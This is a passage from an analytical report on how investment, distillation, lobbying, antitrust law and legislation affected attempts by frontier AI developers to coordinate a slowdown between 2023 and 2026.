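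The UK's AI Security Institute compared only the hacking ability of closed models and open-weight ones, which anybody can download. Open-weight models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. Amodei's November estimate of the lead over China, rarely more than six to twelve months, was slightly longer than Meserole's. Open-weight models pose a particular problem for an agreement because a developer can't recall one after releasing it, and users can cheaply train away its refusals.

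Meserole described a fall in American developers' lead from around 15 months to around five. If they can safely slow down only while they are ahead, that fall cut the time available by about two-thirds. Meserole blamed distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

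American companies could make distillation harder by pooling what they know about suspicious accounts and prompts. But Meserole said that his members had not even discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. This lack of coordination on a fairly small problem has probably reduced the lead that a slowdown would require. Coordination problems can therefore make each other worse, although in this case no attempt at coordination failed, because the companies' lawyers stopped them from trying.

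OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Broken partnerships at OpenAI then added two more competitors. Anthropic's founders left after disagreeing with the company's direction, and Elon Musk started xAI, now SpaceXAI, after falling out with it. These disputes centered on one company and were not failed agreements between developers, but they suggest that a loss of trust can end cooperation and create a lasting rival. The pause letter did not create a competitor in this way. Musk signed it, but he had registered xAI nearly two weeks before it appeared.

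### Lobbying

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The larger increase came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before Wiener introduced SB 1047. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, argues that the fight over SB 1047 "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation". It says that much of the industry spent a year telling Congress it wanted regulation and then fought the bill, and that eight Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom the bill could harm California's economy. Republicans later targeted groups that supported similar laws, and Senator Ted Cruz opened an investigation into one of them in April 2025.

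This is a direct claim that a failed attempt strengthens its opponents, but it is an assertion by a group with a side in the argument. The same account also describes a retreat from regulation in the European Union, which dropped a planned AI liability law in February 2025, after it had already passed its AI Act. If politicians backed away from regulation both where it had failed and where it had succeeded, a cause common to both places, such as fear of falling behind or pressure from the new American government, is likelier than the failed attempt.

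The evidence about political committees is better. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Meta set up its own committees at around the same time. Less than two months before Leading the Future started, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill.

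The timing and the target suggest that particular legislative fights helped to create this lobby. But in those fights the industry had failed to block state laws, and Bores's bill had passed both houses in New York. Advancing regulation seems to have provoked the spending, which is a reason to expect opposition after a success as well. The founders also had a model in Fairshake, which spent more than $130 million for cryptocurrency companies in the 2024 elections. One of the committee's leaders had worked for Fairshake.

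Supporters of regulation have organised too:

- **PauseAI** began in the spring of 2023, soon after the pause letter, and took up the demand that companies had ignored.
- **Encode** co-sponsored SB 1047, then SB 53, and according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) it backed a federal bill on AI cooperation in July 2026.
- **Public First**, which two former members of Congress started in November 2025, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm in February 2026.

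Anthropic's gift to Public First was about a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, so the opponents have more money. Public First was largely a response to those opponents. PauseAI and Encode are better evidence about the effects of failure, because PauseAI grew around a proposal that nobody adopted and Encode continued its work after a veto.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

A company may slow down alone without breaking US competition law. The difficulty begins when rivals agree to do it together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, written for the legal site Lawfare, explain the problem in much the same steps:

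1. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The essential element is an agreement.
2. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which means weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to restrict output are usually in this group.
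3. Rivals who agree to stop developing or releasing products are, in form, restricting output.
4. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public.

The federal government, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue the companies, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each for six months, their losses would be $300 million and the companies would owe $900 million.

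The risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead assesses four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to have their models tested and to pause when one fails | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
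| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when any developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to pause | None from obeying the law |

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would all make a pause more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Conditional commitments could also be used as evidence of an agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so too. If a rival publicly replied that it would do the same, and both then stopped, a plaintiff could describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. Such a case could still fail, because courts require more than similar behaviour by competitors.

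On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They rely mostly on the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September, and they cite *Pacing the Frontier* as an earlier step. They don't object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for rules. Their case looks weak because Hassabis and Musk promised nothing definite.

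A lawsuit can discourage the next attempt at coordination even if it fails. Company lawyers now have an actual complaint to show anyone who wants to reply to a rival's proposal on social media. Of the obstacles that grew between 2023 and 2026, the lawsuit has the clearest link to a particular attempt at coordination. But it followed an apparent success, and the plaintiffs would have had nothing to sue over if the other executives had rejected Amodei's plan.

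### Proposals to change the law

Felstead's 2025 paper considers several remedies. Congress could amend a law that protects joint research. That law makes courts apply the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes most agreements to restrict output, so safety pauses would need a narrow exception. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say how they would probably respond to a plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

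The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, though guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs. The agencies withdrew their previous general guidelines in December 2024. Those had treated joint research as safe if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. With five frontier developers, two could have worked together under that test, but a pause that all five joined would have failed it.

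According to Felstead's 2026 article, the cleanest solution is a law that obliges developers to stop at specified capability levels, but it is also the least likely to be adopted soon. Companies ask for legislation partly because they may lawfully lobby together for a limit on the pace of development, while privately agreeing to the same limit could lead to an antitrust case.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed something less demanding. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let developers agree to delay the training or release of AI to reduce listed risks, including AI that people can't control and AI that improves itself. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department first, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely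 to reduce those risks. The government could still get a court order against a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Officials had announced in April 2014 that such sharing was generally lawful, but companies remained nervous until Congress passed the law 20 months later. Earlier versions had stalled in the Senate in 2012 and 2013, so here too failed bills didn't prevent a later one from passing.

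### The government's answer

By mid-November 2026 the companies still had no antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown. Support had looked stronger earlier in the year. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

After the companies asked for room to slow down together, officials became openly suspicious. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior American official was more receptive, saying that enforcers needed to hear more before judging safety collaborations, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October the administration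 was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

The September appeal may therefore have turned a narrow technical amendment into a public dispute about monopoly. The order of events is consistent with this, but many of these people already distrusted large technology companies. Critics outside government shared their suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

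The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust specialists questioned in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought companies could rely on ordinary standard-setting bodies.

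The White House Accord doesn't remove the antitrust risk. The companies that signed it are to meet regularly about common standards, but the Supreme Court decided in 1940 that informal approval from officials doesn't excuse an agreement between competitors. Audits and common tests are also much easier to defend than a limit on training.

It's hard to tell how much antitrust law holds developers back from coordinating. A Just Security article calls fear of it a central factor, but its writers helped develop the proposal behind Schiff's bill. Altman had played down the need for an exemption, and a company that doesn't want to slow down can always use legal risk as an excuse. An exemption would at least show which companies had been doing that.

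### What has become easier

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. According to Felstead, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on making the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML has an almost total monopoly on a machine that TSMC needs. Governments that wanted to know who could train a frontier model could therefore start with a short list of suppliers. This concentration developed over decades for commercial and technical reasons, and China is trying hard to end its dependence on these companies.

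Developers have also become more willing to let outsiders look at their work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, though Felstead notes that the exercise was limited because the models were already on sale. Embedded evaluators, with offices, badges and company laptops, should see far more. On 3 December, the signatories of the Accord and Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

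Verification has advanced less than evaluators' access to AI companies. An evaluator inside one company can see whether that company has stopped a training run, but rival companies or governments need evidence that both sides can trust. Anthropic wrote in June as if no adequate system for providing such evidence existed yet.

Public concern about AI rose early and then levelled off. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 50% in 2025. ChatGPT became popular and the pause letter appeared between the first two surveys, so these figures can't separate their effects. Still, the letter's failure doesn't seem to have made the public less worried.

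### Which changes came from failed attempts?

| Change | Main causes | Contribution of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| More investment and debt | Demand for AI, hopes of profit | None visible |
| Smaller lead over China and open-weight models | Distillation, spread of methods | None visible, though too little cooperation against distillation probably helped |
| Political committees against regulation | State laws that were advancing, the cryptocurrency model | The industry's failure to block state laws |
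| Organised supporters of regulation | Public worry, the opposing committees | Some, since campaigners built on the pause letter and SB 1047 |
| Antitrust risk | A law from 1890, the loss of the old guidelines | A lawsuit over the September statements, which had not yet failed |
| Outside evaluators | Accidents, company policies, the Accord | Some, through frameworks that survived after promises to pause |

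The largest obstacles, investment and the shrinking lead, can't be traced to any failed attempt to coordinate developers. Particular attempts did lead to lobbying and the lawsuit, but the opponents of those attempts were reacting to advancing regulation and to rivals who seemed to agree. Anyone worried about provoking opposition therefore has at least as much reason to worry about attempts that look likely to succeed as about those that look likely to fail.
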